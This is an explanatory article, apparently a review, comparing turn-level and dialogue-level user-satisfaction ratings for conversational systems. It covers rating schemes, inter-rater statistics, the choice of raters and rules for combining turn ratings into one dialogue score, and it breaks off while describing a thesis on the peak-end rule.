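# Turn-level versus dialogue-level user satisfaction in conversational systems

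## What a turn rating and a dialogue rating measure

User satisfaction is one of the main measures of how well a conversational system works. Such systems include telephone booking lines, voice assistants like Amazon's Alexa, customer-service chatbots and assistants built on large language models. A person can rate a single reply (the turn level) or the whole conversation, usually once it is over (the dialogue level). The two ratings often disagree, even when they come from the same person, so a developer who uses one in place of the other can misjudge a system or train it towards the wrong goal.

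The practice of rating conversational systems goes back to the telephone systems of the 1990s. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed a way to evaluate services such as a spoken train timetable, using a survey of callers' satisfaction as the standard. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) had three raters score each step of calls to a bus information line. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used scores that 115 people gave to the replies they themselves received from an assistant.

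*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definitions of the units of a conversation. A turn is one party's contribution, whether one sentence or several. An exchange is two consecutive turns by different speakers, and a dialogue is a series of exchanges. Some authors call a dialogue a "session", and some call a request together with its reply a turn. Under either meaning of "turn", a turn rating is a rating of one system reply, given what came before it.

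Satisfaction is harder to define. Schmitt and colleagues found no rigorous definition in the literature and argued that only the user can determine it, so they called their own raters' scores Interaction Quality instead. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) adopts a workable definition from earlier work on search: the fulfilment of a desire or goal that the user has specified. Turn-level satisfaction is how satisfied the user is with one reply or, in some studies, with the dialogue up to that point. Dialogue-level satisfaction is how satisfied the user is with the whole dialogue. A rating is first-party if the user gives it and third-party if it comes from an expert, a crowdworker or a model that only reads or hears the dialogue.

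### A train ticket in five replies

Suppose a traveller wants to change her train ticket from Tuesday to Thursday. She writes to the railway's chat assistant and rates each reply on its own, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

| Reply | What the system does | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misunderstands the request and explains how to get a refund | 2 |
| 2 | Offers trains on the wrong date | 1 |
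| 3 | Asks whether she wants to leave in the morning or the evening | 3 |
| 4 | Lists the right trains | 4 |
| 5 | Confirms the new booking | 5 |

The turn ratings in the table do not determine how she would rate the whole dialogue. She might give it a 4 because she has her ticket, or a 2 because she had to correct the system twice over a job that should have taken a minute. She gave the last reply a 5 because it confirmed the right train, and it would have deserved a 5 however many corrections came before it. She gave the second reply a 1 before she could know whether the system would recover. The mean (3), the lowest rating (1) or the last rating (5) could each serve as a single score, but choosing among them already assumes how her turn ratings relate to her overall satisfaction.

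*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user wants a cab to work. The system asks for a pick-up time (rated 5), then quotes a fare of $50 and asks for confirmation (5). The user says no and cancels, but the system books the cab anyway and charges the card (1). The three ratings average 3.7, but the overall rating is 1. Both this user and the traveller gave one reply the lowest possible score. The traveller had to send one more message, while the cab user paid for a ride he had refused. A rater who sees only the bad reply cannot tell which kind of dialogue it belongs to.

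Turn and dialogue ratings are also only loosely related in larger collections. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 12 experts to rate 20 customer-service dialogues each. The experts were satisfied with the system overall but still marked about 12% of the turns as unsatisfying. In Siro and colleagues' study, crowdworkers judged 40 conversations about film recommendations. Of the replies they found relevant, 96% were in dialogues they rated satisfactory overall. The share was lower for irrelevant replies, but still 43%.

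Those ratings came from third parties, whereas *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) collected both levels of rating from the users themselves. In the study, 51 people put real questions to human agents who played the part of a search system, then rated each turn and afterwards the whole dialogue. The researchers paired a satisfying dialogue with an unsatisfying one by the same user and tested whether that user's turn ratings could identify the satisfying one. Simple averages and similar rules did so about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A full set of turn ratings therefore usually shows which dialogue the user preferred, but it was wrong for roughly one pair in eight even under fairly favourable conditions: the pairs left out close calls between two good or two bad dialogues, and each user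 rated the turns and the whole dialogue in one sitting.

### Satisfaction, success, quality and preference

An evaluator can check task success without asking the user, for example by checking whether a traveller got a seat on a Thursday train. Walker and colleagues did this by comparing the information exchanged in a call, such as the departure city and time, with an answer key for the scenario. They kept satisfaction separate, and their example, which uses invented numbers, shows why. One caller gets everything she asked for but gives the lowest satisfaction score in the table, after 46 utterances, 30 of which were spent repairing misunderstandings. Bodigutla and colleagues add that measuring success misses frustration during the dialogue and requires an evaluator who knows what the user wanted.

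Users also commonly give satisfied ratings to failed tasks. *GAUGE* (2026) had three annotators rate 150 transcripts from a benchmark of task-oriented agents. Across this panel and four sets of ratings by language models, between 47.6% and 59.5% of the satisfied ratings went to tasks that the agent had failed. The annotators also rated deliberately damaged versions of an agent's work, and the one they rated highest (4.6 out of 7) was a transcript that broke off mid-task with nothing achieved. Annotators may be easier to please than real customers, who need the ticket and will eventually discover that it doesn't exist. But the traveller rates the chat before she gets to the station, so she would still give the confirmation a 5 if the system had never made the booking.

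Two recent benchmarks with simulated users find similar gaps. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), one user wants a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent replies with a list of options and meets three of the four scoring criteria, but the user rates it 2 out of 5. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores task success separately from needs, meaning whether the assistant helped in the way the user had asked. Self-doubting users, who want a fact checked against the record, had the highest average score for success (78.7) and the lowest for needs (37.1). Because a model plays the user in both benchmarks, these results show that the two scores can diverge but are weaker evidence of how often they do so among people.

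Response quality is how good a reply is by standards that hold for any user, such as accuracy, relevance and fluency. Satisfaction also depends on the particular user. Wang and colleagues give the example of a concise recommendation that pleases someone who likes direct answers but disappoints someone who expected detailed steps. Similarly, a specialist might call the clarifying question in the traveller's third reply the best move available because it prevents another wrong list, but the traveller gives it a 3 because it is one more thing to answer. A small user study in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) supports this distinction. When 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents, more clarification could improve the interaction but also make it feel like more effort. Participants praised one agent for its questions but also criticised it for asking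 too many, or ones that were too generic. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared users' ratings of coding agents with benchmark results and found that higher benchmark scores did not always come with higher ratings.

A preference is a choice between two replies to the same message, and it doesn't show how satisfied the user is with either one. If the assistant had drafted two versions of its second reply, both for the wrong date, the traveller could have picked the politer one and still been thoroughly dissatisfied. Researchers can derive a preference from two ratings that differ, but not the ratings from a preference. Chu and colleagues derive preferences this way, comparing only ratings by the same user because people apply the scale differently.

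### Why anyone collects both

Turn ratings show where a chat went wrong. If the railway learns only that the traveller gave the chat a 3, its engineers cannot tell whether to fix the part that recognises requests or the part that reads dates. The turn ratings of 2 and 1 point to both. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about language model assistants, where an overall score can also give too little weight to the few replies that decided the user's experience.

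Turn ratings also make it possible to act before the conversation ends. Schmitt and colleagues had telephone services in mind, where a system that can estimate mid-call that things are going wrong can change its strategy or pass the caller to a human operator. The railway could do the same after the second reply, whereas an end-of-chat rating would arrive after the traveller had left.

A dialogue rating reflects the outcome and the total effort, which do not belong to any single reply. The traveller wrote two corrections and answered a question, and none of her five turn ratings covers that combined effort. An analyst cannot judge its effect by counting turns, because an extra turn does not always affect satisfaction in the same way. Siro and colleagues' crowdworkers judged a film dialogue inefficient if no suitable suggestion came within three exchanges, yet they rated about 64% of the inefficient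 dialogues satisfactory. Their comments suggest that they forgave the delay as long as the system eventually suggested a good film. In Chu and colleagues' search data, the satisfying dialogues were slightly longer than the others (3.15 agent turns against 2.62), probably because good answers prompted further questions. Deriu and colleagues note that designers of social chatbots want long conversations, while a booking system should finish quickly. An overall rating lets users weigh their own effort against the outcome.

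### The statistics

A rating scale is an ordered set of answers, most often 1 to 5 with a label for each number. Users may not see the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ compares their rank order. When Wang and colleagues had a language model score replies by general criteria of quality, its scores had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.21 with the users' own. The correlation rose to 0.36 when they gave the model a summary of how each user had rated earlier conversations and adjusted its scores to that user's habits. Part of this gain may come simply from learning which users rate generously.

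Kappa (κ) measures how often raters give the same answer, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

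Kappa and correlation can differ widely on the same ratings. Schmitt and colleagues' raters had a mean κ of only 0.31 but a Spearman correlation of 0.72, which happens when people see the same rises and falls but choose neighbouring numbers. In a more extreme case, Chu and colleagues' third-party raters had a κ of about −0.13, although on more than 85% of items either all three agreed or one was a single point away from the other two. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises large gaps more than small ones, so it suits rating scales better.

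The F-score measures how well a method finds the members of one class, usually the dissatisfying replies. It combines precision P (the share of flagged replies that are dissatisfying) with recall R (the share of dissatisfying replies that the method flags) as 2PR / (P + R). Accuracy would mislead because most ratings are high. In Wang and colleagues' data, 6,799 of 8,060 replies received a 4 or a 5, so a program that called every reply satisfying would be right 84% of the time, but it would find none of the dissatisfying ones and its F-score for that class would be 0.

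An F-score also depends on which ratings the researcher counts as dissatisfied. Wang and colleagues count a 3 as dissatisfied, while Bodigutla and colleagues count it as satisfied, so the traveller's clarifying question would be a failure that should be detected in the first study and an acceptable reply in the second.

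## Deciding what to ask, when to ask it and whom to ask

A turn rating can be local, covering only the current reply, or cumulative, covering the dialogue up to and including that reply. Both may appear on screen as the same row of five stars under a message, and a rater without instructions can shift from one to the other halfway through a chat.

The table shows the earlier example of the traveller and her train ticket. It lists her own local ratings next to the scores a careful expert might give under two published schemes, Response Quality (local) and Interaction Quality (cumulative).

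| Reply | Her own rating | Response Quality | Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misunderstands the request | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Offers trains on the wrong date | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Asks about morning or evening | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Lists the right trains | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5. Confirms the booking | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the cumulative column, the reply with the wrong trains and the reply with the right trains both score 3, so an engineer looking for the faulty reply would learn little from it. The local columns show the fault immediately, but the 4 for the right trains barely reflects the earlier trouble, which a supervisor would want to know about when deciding whether to step into the chat.

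### Interaction Quality

Schmitt and colleagues designed Interaction Quality for a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Their three "experts" were advanced students of computer science and engineering, who scored 4,885 exchanges in 200 recorded calls from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad) while trying to take the caller's point of view. In an earlier project by Higashinaka and colleagues, raters' scores had correlated at only 0.04 to 0.32, so Schmitt and colleagues wrote 16 guidelines. In substance they are these:

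- Every call starts at 5, and the caller's first input also gets a 5, because nothing has happened yet that anyone could rate.
- The rater keeps the history in mind and normally moves the score by no more than one point per exchange.
- The score may fall by two points for hot anger or sudden frustration. It may drop straight to 1 if the call collapses, for example when a frustrated caller hangs up.
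- After a long bad stretch the score recovers slowly and the rater judges the rest more critically, though a reasonable result at the end can still raise it.
- The score may rise by two points when callers realise that they caused the trouble themselves, change their approach and succeed.
- A request for help does not have to lower the score. Nor does anger, and the rater should work out whether the dialogue caused it.
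- If the system replies that a request is outside its scope, the task can still count as completed.
- When a caller makes several independent queries, the rater judges each one without regard to the earlier ones. The first score of a new query equals the last score of the previous query.

Some of these rules assume things about callers. Schmitt and colleagues start everyone at 5 because they saw no way to predict a different starting score, but a person who has used the line before may well already be annoyed when they call. The one-point limit also makes neighbouring scores similar, however different the replies were.

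A cumulative score can keep falling as errors add up, so it can reflect a call that is worse as a whole than any single prompt in it. In one of their low-scoring calls, for example, a caller wants the 28X bus to the airport. The system hears "56C", then guesses a departure time of 11 p.m., then a departure stop he never mentioned. About 30 prompts in, it says that the airport and the airport are the same stop, and he hangs up a few prompts later.

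The final label for each exchange is the median of the three scores. A majority vote would have left 21% of the exchanges without a label, because all three raters disagreed on them. If the raters gave 1, 2 and 5, the mean would round to 3, which nobody chose, whereas the median is 2. Individual raters agreed better with the median (average κ 0.61) than with the rounded mean (0.50). Part of that advantage is automatic, because the median of three scores always equals at least one of them.

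The rules also worked with other raters. In *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues had three students apply them to 201 calls from the following year. The raters' scores correlated at 0.69, compared with 0.72 in the original set, and the median was again the better label. The average score rose from 3.39 to 4.46, which the researchers thought might reflect an improved version of the bus system. More lenient raters could also explain some of the rise.

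*On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compared users' ratings with experts' ratings. In a laboratory study, 38 people made 128 calls to the bus line and rated all 2,897 exchanges themselves. Experts then rated the same exchanges. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted κ of 0.5, and the researchers concluded that expert ratings are similar enough to replace users' ratings for most purposes. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in the users' rankings unexplained (0.66² is about 0.44). Both groups also started every call at 5, which probably raised the correlation.

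### Response Quality

Researchers at Amazon wanted a scheme for Alexa, whose users jump from music to calendars to the weather within one conversation. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, define the five points of Response Quality as follows:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrible | The system fails to understand and fulfil the request |
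| 2 | Bad | It understands the request but does not satisfy it in any way |
| 3 | OK | It satisfies the request partially, or explains how the user can get it fulfilled |
| 4 | Good | It satisfies the request but gives more information than the user wanted, or takes extra turns to get there |
| 5 | Excellent | It satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

Annotators listen to the audio with the full conversation available. They do not have to keep a running score, but they may use what the user says next, such as an irritated repetition of the request. The final score is the mean of three annotators' ratings. The definition of a 4 refers to "extra turns", which an annotator cannot spot from one reply, so applying it still requires some of the earlier conversation.

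The definitions also explain why the expert in the first table reverses the traveller's first two scores. The expert gives the refund instructions a 1 because the system misunderstood the traveller, and the trains on the wrong date a 2 because it understood what she wanted but failed to provide it. The traveller scores the replies without diagnosing the failures, and she gives the second one the lower score because the system has by then failed her twice.

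To test the scheme, the Amazon researchers gave eight users 30 goals to achieve with Alexa. The users rated each response by itself for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Three annotators then rated Response Quality on 950 turns from the first half, and three others rated Interaction Quality on 700 turns from the second.

| | Correlation between annotators | Correlation with users' turn ratings |
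|---|---|---|
| Response Quality | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Interaction Quality | 0.20 | 0.32 |

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), another account of the test, gives 0.26 and 0.36 for Interaction Quality, still far below the 0.66 from the bus line.

The rule about independent queries is a likely cause. Most calls to a bus information line have one purpose, but an Alexa user may ask for the latest hits, interrupt the music to cancel an appointment, and then ask to cancel it only if it is raining. An annotator has to decide whether the last request continues the previous one or starts a new goal, because that determines how much of the history counts. Annotators agreed poorly on where each new goal began (κ = 0.16). Users also struggled with the cumulative question. The researchers had to discard turns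 for which users were unsure of their own ratings, which is why the Interaction Quality set is smaller.

The test still favours the local scheme in some ways. The scheme's designers ran the test, and six of the eight Alexa functions treated every request as self-contained, so there was little history to judge. The 0.94 also depends on practised annotators, as three novices reached 0.75 on another set of 400 turns. The bus line results suggest that a cumulative rating works reasonably well for a long call with one purpose, but a local rating is safer for an assistant that handles unrelated requests.

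### Interrupting the user, or asking afterwards

Both schemes rely on outside raters, mainly because researchers rarely ask live users to rate every exchange. Ultes and colleagues explain that telephone callers would have to press a button or speak a score each time. That would lengthen a call they may be paying for, when most of them only want a quick answer, and some might not call again. Calls for bus information in the original Pittsburgh collection averaged 25 exchanges, each of which the caller would have had to rate.

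Interrupting users for ratings can also alter the satisfaction being measured. Schmitt and colleagues describe an experiment by Engelbrecht and colleagues in which a restaurant information system halted after every step while the participant gave a rating, so the ratings partly reflected the halts. The Amazon researchers likewise argue that asking Alexa users for feedback mid-conversation is intrusive and may itself cause dissatisfaction.

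Laboratory participants will tolerate this, but their tasks are invented. A participant told to find a bus to the airport, for example, doesn't have a flight to catch. Schmitt and colleagues describe a dilemma between having real users carry out fake tasks in an artificial setting and having experts pretend to be the users of real calls.

In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) collected ratings without interrupting the dialogue. People chatted with an animated agent for 15 to 20 minutes, then immediately watched a video of the conversation and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. This at least doubles the time each participant must give, and hindsight can affect the ratings. A traveller who watched a replay of her chat would already know that the system recovers, and might forgive the wrong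 trains more easily than she did when they appeared.

### How much of the dialogue an annotator sees

For outside raters, the equivalent of choosing when to ask is choosing how much of the conversation to show. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers judge the same replies from 40 film-recommendation dialogues with none, part or all of the preceding conversation. Workers rated relevance (yes or no) and usefulness (three levels) in separate tasks. Those who saw no history gave higher ratings, apparently because they had no grounds for marking a reply down. For example, someone who does not know which day a traveller asked for cannot tell that a list of trains is for the wrong day.

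More history did not always help workers agree.

| Earlier dialogue shown | κ for relevance | κ for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the message stating the user's request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The usefulness workers also saw the user's next message, which sometimes contradicted earlier messages in the full history. For example, a user might say he would watch a film that he had earlier said he had already seen. In the last row, workers read only one extra message and agreed more than they did with the whole dialogue. This doesn't show that their labels were more accurate, because the researchers had no ratings from the real users to check against. Only about 15% of the usefulness labels were the same with no history as with the full history.

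In a companion experiment, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, varied whether crowdworkers saw the user's next message when rating 100 replies on a scale from 0 to 100. In one example, a user wants something light but thought-provoking and the system suggests *The Matrix*, which seems passable until the user answers that this was not what he had in mind. Seeing the next message lowered the median usefulness rating from 70 to 56 and raised the correlation between usefulness ratings and two experts' satisfaction ratings from 0.55 to 0.66. For relevance, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.51, perhaps because some workers gave high marks to irrelevant suggestions that the user accepted.

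Seeing the user's next message helps an annotator who is standing in for the user, but hinders one who should judge the reply on its merits. Response Quality annotators use this message, for example, while other projects deliberately hide it, so two sets of "turn satisfaction" labels may not be comparable.

### The USS dataset

One of those projects is User Satisfaction Simulation (USS), a collection of 6,800 dialogues that Sun and colleagues had labelled at both the turn and dialogue levels. Researchers studying satisfaction often use it because it is large and public, so the source of its labels matters. Forty hired annotators supplied them by reading the text afterwards; the people in the dialogues did not rate their own satisfaction.

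Nearly half of the dialogues in USS (3,300) come from a real Chinese online shop, and the rest come from four English research collections about bookings and films. Sun and colleagues used an emotion detection program to select only conversations with signs of anger, disgust, fear or sadness, so USS provides little evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong.

Annotators scored satisfaction from 1 to 5 at each user message, based only on the conversation before it, and then scored the whole dialogue. The definitions of the five scores are nearly word for word those of Response Quality, but the labels run from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". At least three people rated each dialogue, and a fourth checked cases where all three differed. Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss κ (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574, but the researchers had removed the annotators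 who disagreed with the rest, which by itself raises agreement.

About 83% of the turn labels in USS are 3 ("normal"), whereas Wang and colleagues' users mostly gave their own assistant 4s and 5s. The systems and tasks also differ, so the choice of rater can't explain the whole gap. Still, an outsider has little reason to give an unremarkable reply anything but a middle rating, while a user who got what he wanted may be pleased and rate it higher.

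### Users or outsiders

Besides cost, another reason to use outside raters is that users' ratings vary with their mood, their opinion of the synthetic voice and the noise in the room, none of which a dialogue designer can fix. Schmitt and colleagues expected experts to ignore these influences and concentrate on how the system behaved, but experts may also miss how satisfied the user was.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, compared participants' ratings of social chatbots with those of outside readers. In 1,920 conversations, people had acted out emotional situations with one of four chatbots and then rated the result. New crowdworkers read the same conversations and answered the same questions, with three readers per task. The overall ratings of readers and participants correlated at only 0.32. GPT-4, given detailed instructions, reached 0.59. The readers also barely agreed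 with each other. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

Readers and participants agreed more closely when their scores were averaged by system, but only in part. The Pearson correlation was 0.97, while the rank correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. Readers could tell that one chatbot differed sharply from the others, and a single outlying system is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation. They missed finer differences. Participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but readers' ratings showed no such effect. A company could reasonably use outside readers to discard a clearly inferior chatbot, but not to choose between two decent ones or to find out which customers were unhappy.

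Komatani and colleagues found a similar gap between participants' and outsiders' ratings at both levels. For 60 participants, the correlation between their own ratings of each exchange and the average of five outsiders' ratings was 0.43. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.79, so the outsiders could hardly tell how some participants felt, even from video. For the whole dialogue, 155 participants and the outsiders filled in the same 18-item questionnaire on rapport, and their average scores correlated at 0.34. The outsiders' answers mostly reflected a single overall impression, roughly good against bad, which accounted for 79% of the variation in their answers but only 48% in the participants'.

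The same halo effect appeared in a text-only study. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 film dialogues on 18 qualities. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again rose and fell almost together. Asking outside raters more questions may therefore add very little information.

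Adding outsiders does help. Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between dialogues. When Müller and colleagues ignored who had given each rating, the gap between strict and lenient workers swamped everything else and the reliability of satisfaction came out at zero. When their model allowed for each worker's strictness, one rating had a reliability of 0.30. The reliability of an average over k raters then follows from that of a single rater, R:

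R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.30, three raters give a reliability of 0.56, and it takes seven to reach 0.75, which Müller and colleagues consider good. They had about five raters per dialogue, for a reliability of 0.69. The studies above usually have three, which is a small number for such a subjective judgement.

The number of raters needed depends on the material and the question. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), 109 crowdworkers judged 467 dialogues and their 2,235 system turns with an average α of 0.436, compared with 0.327 for the same qualities in an older film collection. Agreement tends to be highest where the question is narrow and each point on the scale is defined, as in Response Quality, and lowest for qualities such as a chatbot's politeness. Outsiders' opinions can't replace the user's, however many raters there are, because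 seven readers may agree perfectly that the traveller's chat went well without knowing that she missed her lunch break over it.

### The length of the scale

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second and needs no explanation, but it can't record partial success. The traveller who gave the clarifying question a 3 would have had to rate it good or bad. Bodigutla and colleagues chose a five-point scale over a two-point one so that annotators could record how far a reply had succeeded or failed.

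Raters don't use all the detail that longer scales allow. When Siro and colleagues offered a slider from 0 to 100, 60% of the scores were multiples of 5 or 10. The slider also started at 0, the bottom of the scale, which may have pulled some ratings down. They regarded 0 as a neutral starting point that would make workers choose deliberately. Finer scales also tend to lower exact agreement because raters have more scores to choose from.

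The labels matter as much as the number of points. In the original guidelines for Interaction Quality, a 3 means "fair". Ultes and colleagues later described the same 3 as "unsatisfied", on a scale where four of the five points are degrees of dissatisfaction. A railway that switched from one wording to the other could see its scores change even if its dialogue system stayed the same.

### When the rater changes along with the unit

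Many studies that compare turn ratings with dialogue ratings take the turn ratings from experts and the dialogue ratings from users. This is convenient because experts can go through a log at leisure and a user will answer one question at the end. But it means that the two sets of ratings differ in who gave them and when, as well as in what was rated.

In the Alexa study from which the cab example came, Bodigutla and colleagues collected 3,129 dialogues with 20,167 turns. Experts working from the log scored every turn for Response Quality, judging whether the system had met a request on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". Users rated their satisfaction with the whole dialogue as soon as it ended. If the experts give every turn a 4 or a 5 and the user gives the dialogue a 2, the user may have been weighing the total effort, or he might have given several of those turns a 2 himself. The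 data cannot separate these explanations, because no one rated both the turns and the dialogue.

Differences between raters alone can produce a weak correlation. Svikhnushina and Pu kept the unit and the questions the same, changed only who was rating, and got a correlation of 0.32. A correlation of 0.32 between experts' average turn scores and users' overall scores therefore would not show that turn and dialogue ratings measure different things.

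| Study | Turn ratings from | Dialogue ratings from | What changes besides the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues (Alexa, 2020) | Experts | Users | Rater, timing and question |
| Sun and colleagues (USS) | Hired annotators | The same annotators | Little, but no user rated anything |
| Komatani and colleagues | Participants | The same participants | Question (enjoyment, then rapport) |
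| Chu and colleagues (search) | Users | The same users | Little |

Only the last of these designs isolates the difference between a user's view of the turns and the same user's view of the whole dialogue. Even then, people who have just rated every turn may try to make their overall score consistent with those ratings. Researchers can check for this by having some users rate only the dialogue as a whole and comparing the two groups' average overall scores.

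### Checklist for a sound comparison

- Get both ratings from the same person, preferably the user. If experts must rate the turns, have them rate whole dialogues too, and have some users rate turns.
- Use the same scale and the same labels at both levels.
- Tell raters whether a turn rating is local or cumulative, and test them on a good reply that follows two bad ones.
- Decide how much earlier dialogue each rater sees, and whether the user's next message is included.
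- Record when each rating was given, and leave some users uninterrupted as a control.
- Average several outsiders per item and keep track of who gave which score.
- Report agreement among outsiders separately from their correlation with users.
- List the dialogues, turns and raters left out, with the reasons.

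## Combining turn ratings into a dialogue rating

A railway with ratings for thousands of single replies may still want one score per chat, for example to check whether customers were happier this month than last. To get one, it needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns a series of turn ratings into one dialogue score. Two reasonable formulas can rank two chats in opposite orders.

Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the ratings of a dialogue's n replies, in order, and D the score for the whole dialogue. These are the usual rules:

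- **Mean:** D = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n. Every reply counts equally.
- **Minimum:** D = min(r₁, …, rₙ). Only the worst reply counts.
- **Last:** D = rₙ. Only the final reply counts.
- **Weighted mean:** D = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ). Weights that rise through the dialogue represent a recency effect, in which late moments count for more. Falling weights represent a primacy effect, in which early moments do.
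- **Peak-end:** D = (r_peak + rₙ) / 2, where r_peak is the rating of the most intense moment.

### The same ratings in a different order

The traveller who changed her train ticket rated the assistant's five replies 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a commuter uses the same assistant to renew his season ticket. It finds his account at once (5), quotes the right price (4), asks whether he wants a paper or a digital ticket (3), reports that his payment has failed (1) and gives him a phone number to call (2). His ratings are the same as hers in a different order, but only she gets a ticket.

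| Rule | Traveller (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) | Commuter (5, 4, 3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Last | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted mean, weights rising from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Weighted mean, weights falling from 5 to 1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Average of worst and last | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With rising weights, the traveller's score is (1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×5) / 15 = 54/15 = 3.6, and the commuter's is 36/15 = 2.4. Falling weights swap the two scores. The mean and the minimum are the same for both chats because neither depends on the order of the ratings.

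The last row is one version of the peak-end rule, with the worst reply as the peak. In the general rule, the peak is the most intense moment, good or bad. The traveller's 1 and 5 are equally far from the middle of the scale, so either could count as her peak. Using the 5 raises her score from 3.0 to 5.0, and using the commuter's opening 5 raises his from 1.5 to 3.5. An analyst who reports a "peak-end score" therefore has to specify which peak it uses.

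The minimum has a different weakness because it penalises long dialogues. Suppose each reply independently has a one-in-ten chance of earning a 1. About 41% of five-reply dialogues will then contain a 1, compared with 88% of twenty-reply dialogues, even though the replies are equally good in both.

### Where the peak-end rule comes from

The peak-end rule comes from psychological research on how people remember pain and pleasure. Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017) review this research in *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* and explain the model behind it, which Kahneman and colleagues developed. The model divides an experience into moments and distinguishes the feeling at each moment, the total of those feelings, and the feeling a person later remembers. The total counts every moment equally, regardless of order, but remembered feelings often differ from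 it.

In the best-known experiment, participants held a hand in unpleasantly cold water (14°C) for one minute. In a longer trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Most participants chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more total discomfort. The peak-end rule explains this choice, since both trials had the same worst moment but the longer one ended less badly.

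This result rules out the idea that people add up their discomfort, but the plain mean could also explain it. Suppose discomfort is 8 out of 10 in each half-minute at 14°C and 7 in the half-minute at 15°C. The total rises from 16 to 23 in the longer trial, while the mean falls from 8 to 7.7 and the peak-end score from 8 to 7.5. A developer therefore needs more evidence than this experiment to justify dropping the mean.

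The same research describes duration neglect, the finding that an experience's length has little effect on how people remember it. Colonoscopy patients' later reports reflected their worst and final discomfort, but not the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. Neither effect appears in every study that Cockburn and colleagues review. People who heard unpleasant sounds judged longer ones to be worse. Diners neglected the length of a meal, but the best and last courses had no reliable effect.

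All five rules ignore the length of a dialogue, which matters in conversational systems. Twenty replies rated 3 produce the same score as five replies rated 3. But a traveller who needs twenty replies to change a ticket may well be less satisfied than one who needs five, since she has to read them all and answer most of them.

Results from computer tasks are weaker than those from the pain studies. Cockburn and colleagues report that earlier experiments found the predicted preference in only one of three conditions with online forms and one of eight with computer games. In their own two experiments, people dragged objects onto targets while an automatic alignment feature either helped or got in the way. Participants completed two series of the same tasks in different orders, then chose which series they would rather repeat. The first experiment, with 46 participants, gave mixed results. The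 second made the good and bad moments more pronounced, and its 73 participants showed a clear preference for good endings and against bad ones. Good or bad beginnings had no reliable effect. Ordinary computer tasks may not be intense enough to produce the effects seen with pain, and most chats are probably closer in intensity to these tasks than to a painful medical procedure.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) looked for the peak-end rule in conversations and did not find it. Uno used recordings of three-minute video calls between two people, who had afterwards answered questions about their situation, such as whether their interests conflicted and who had more power. Uno tried to predict these answers from estimates of how each speaker had seen the situation at each remark.

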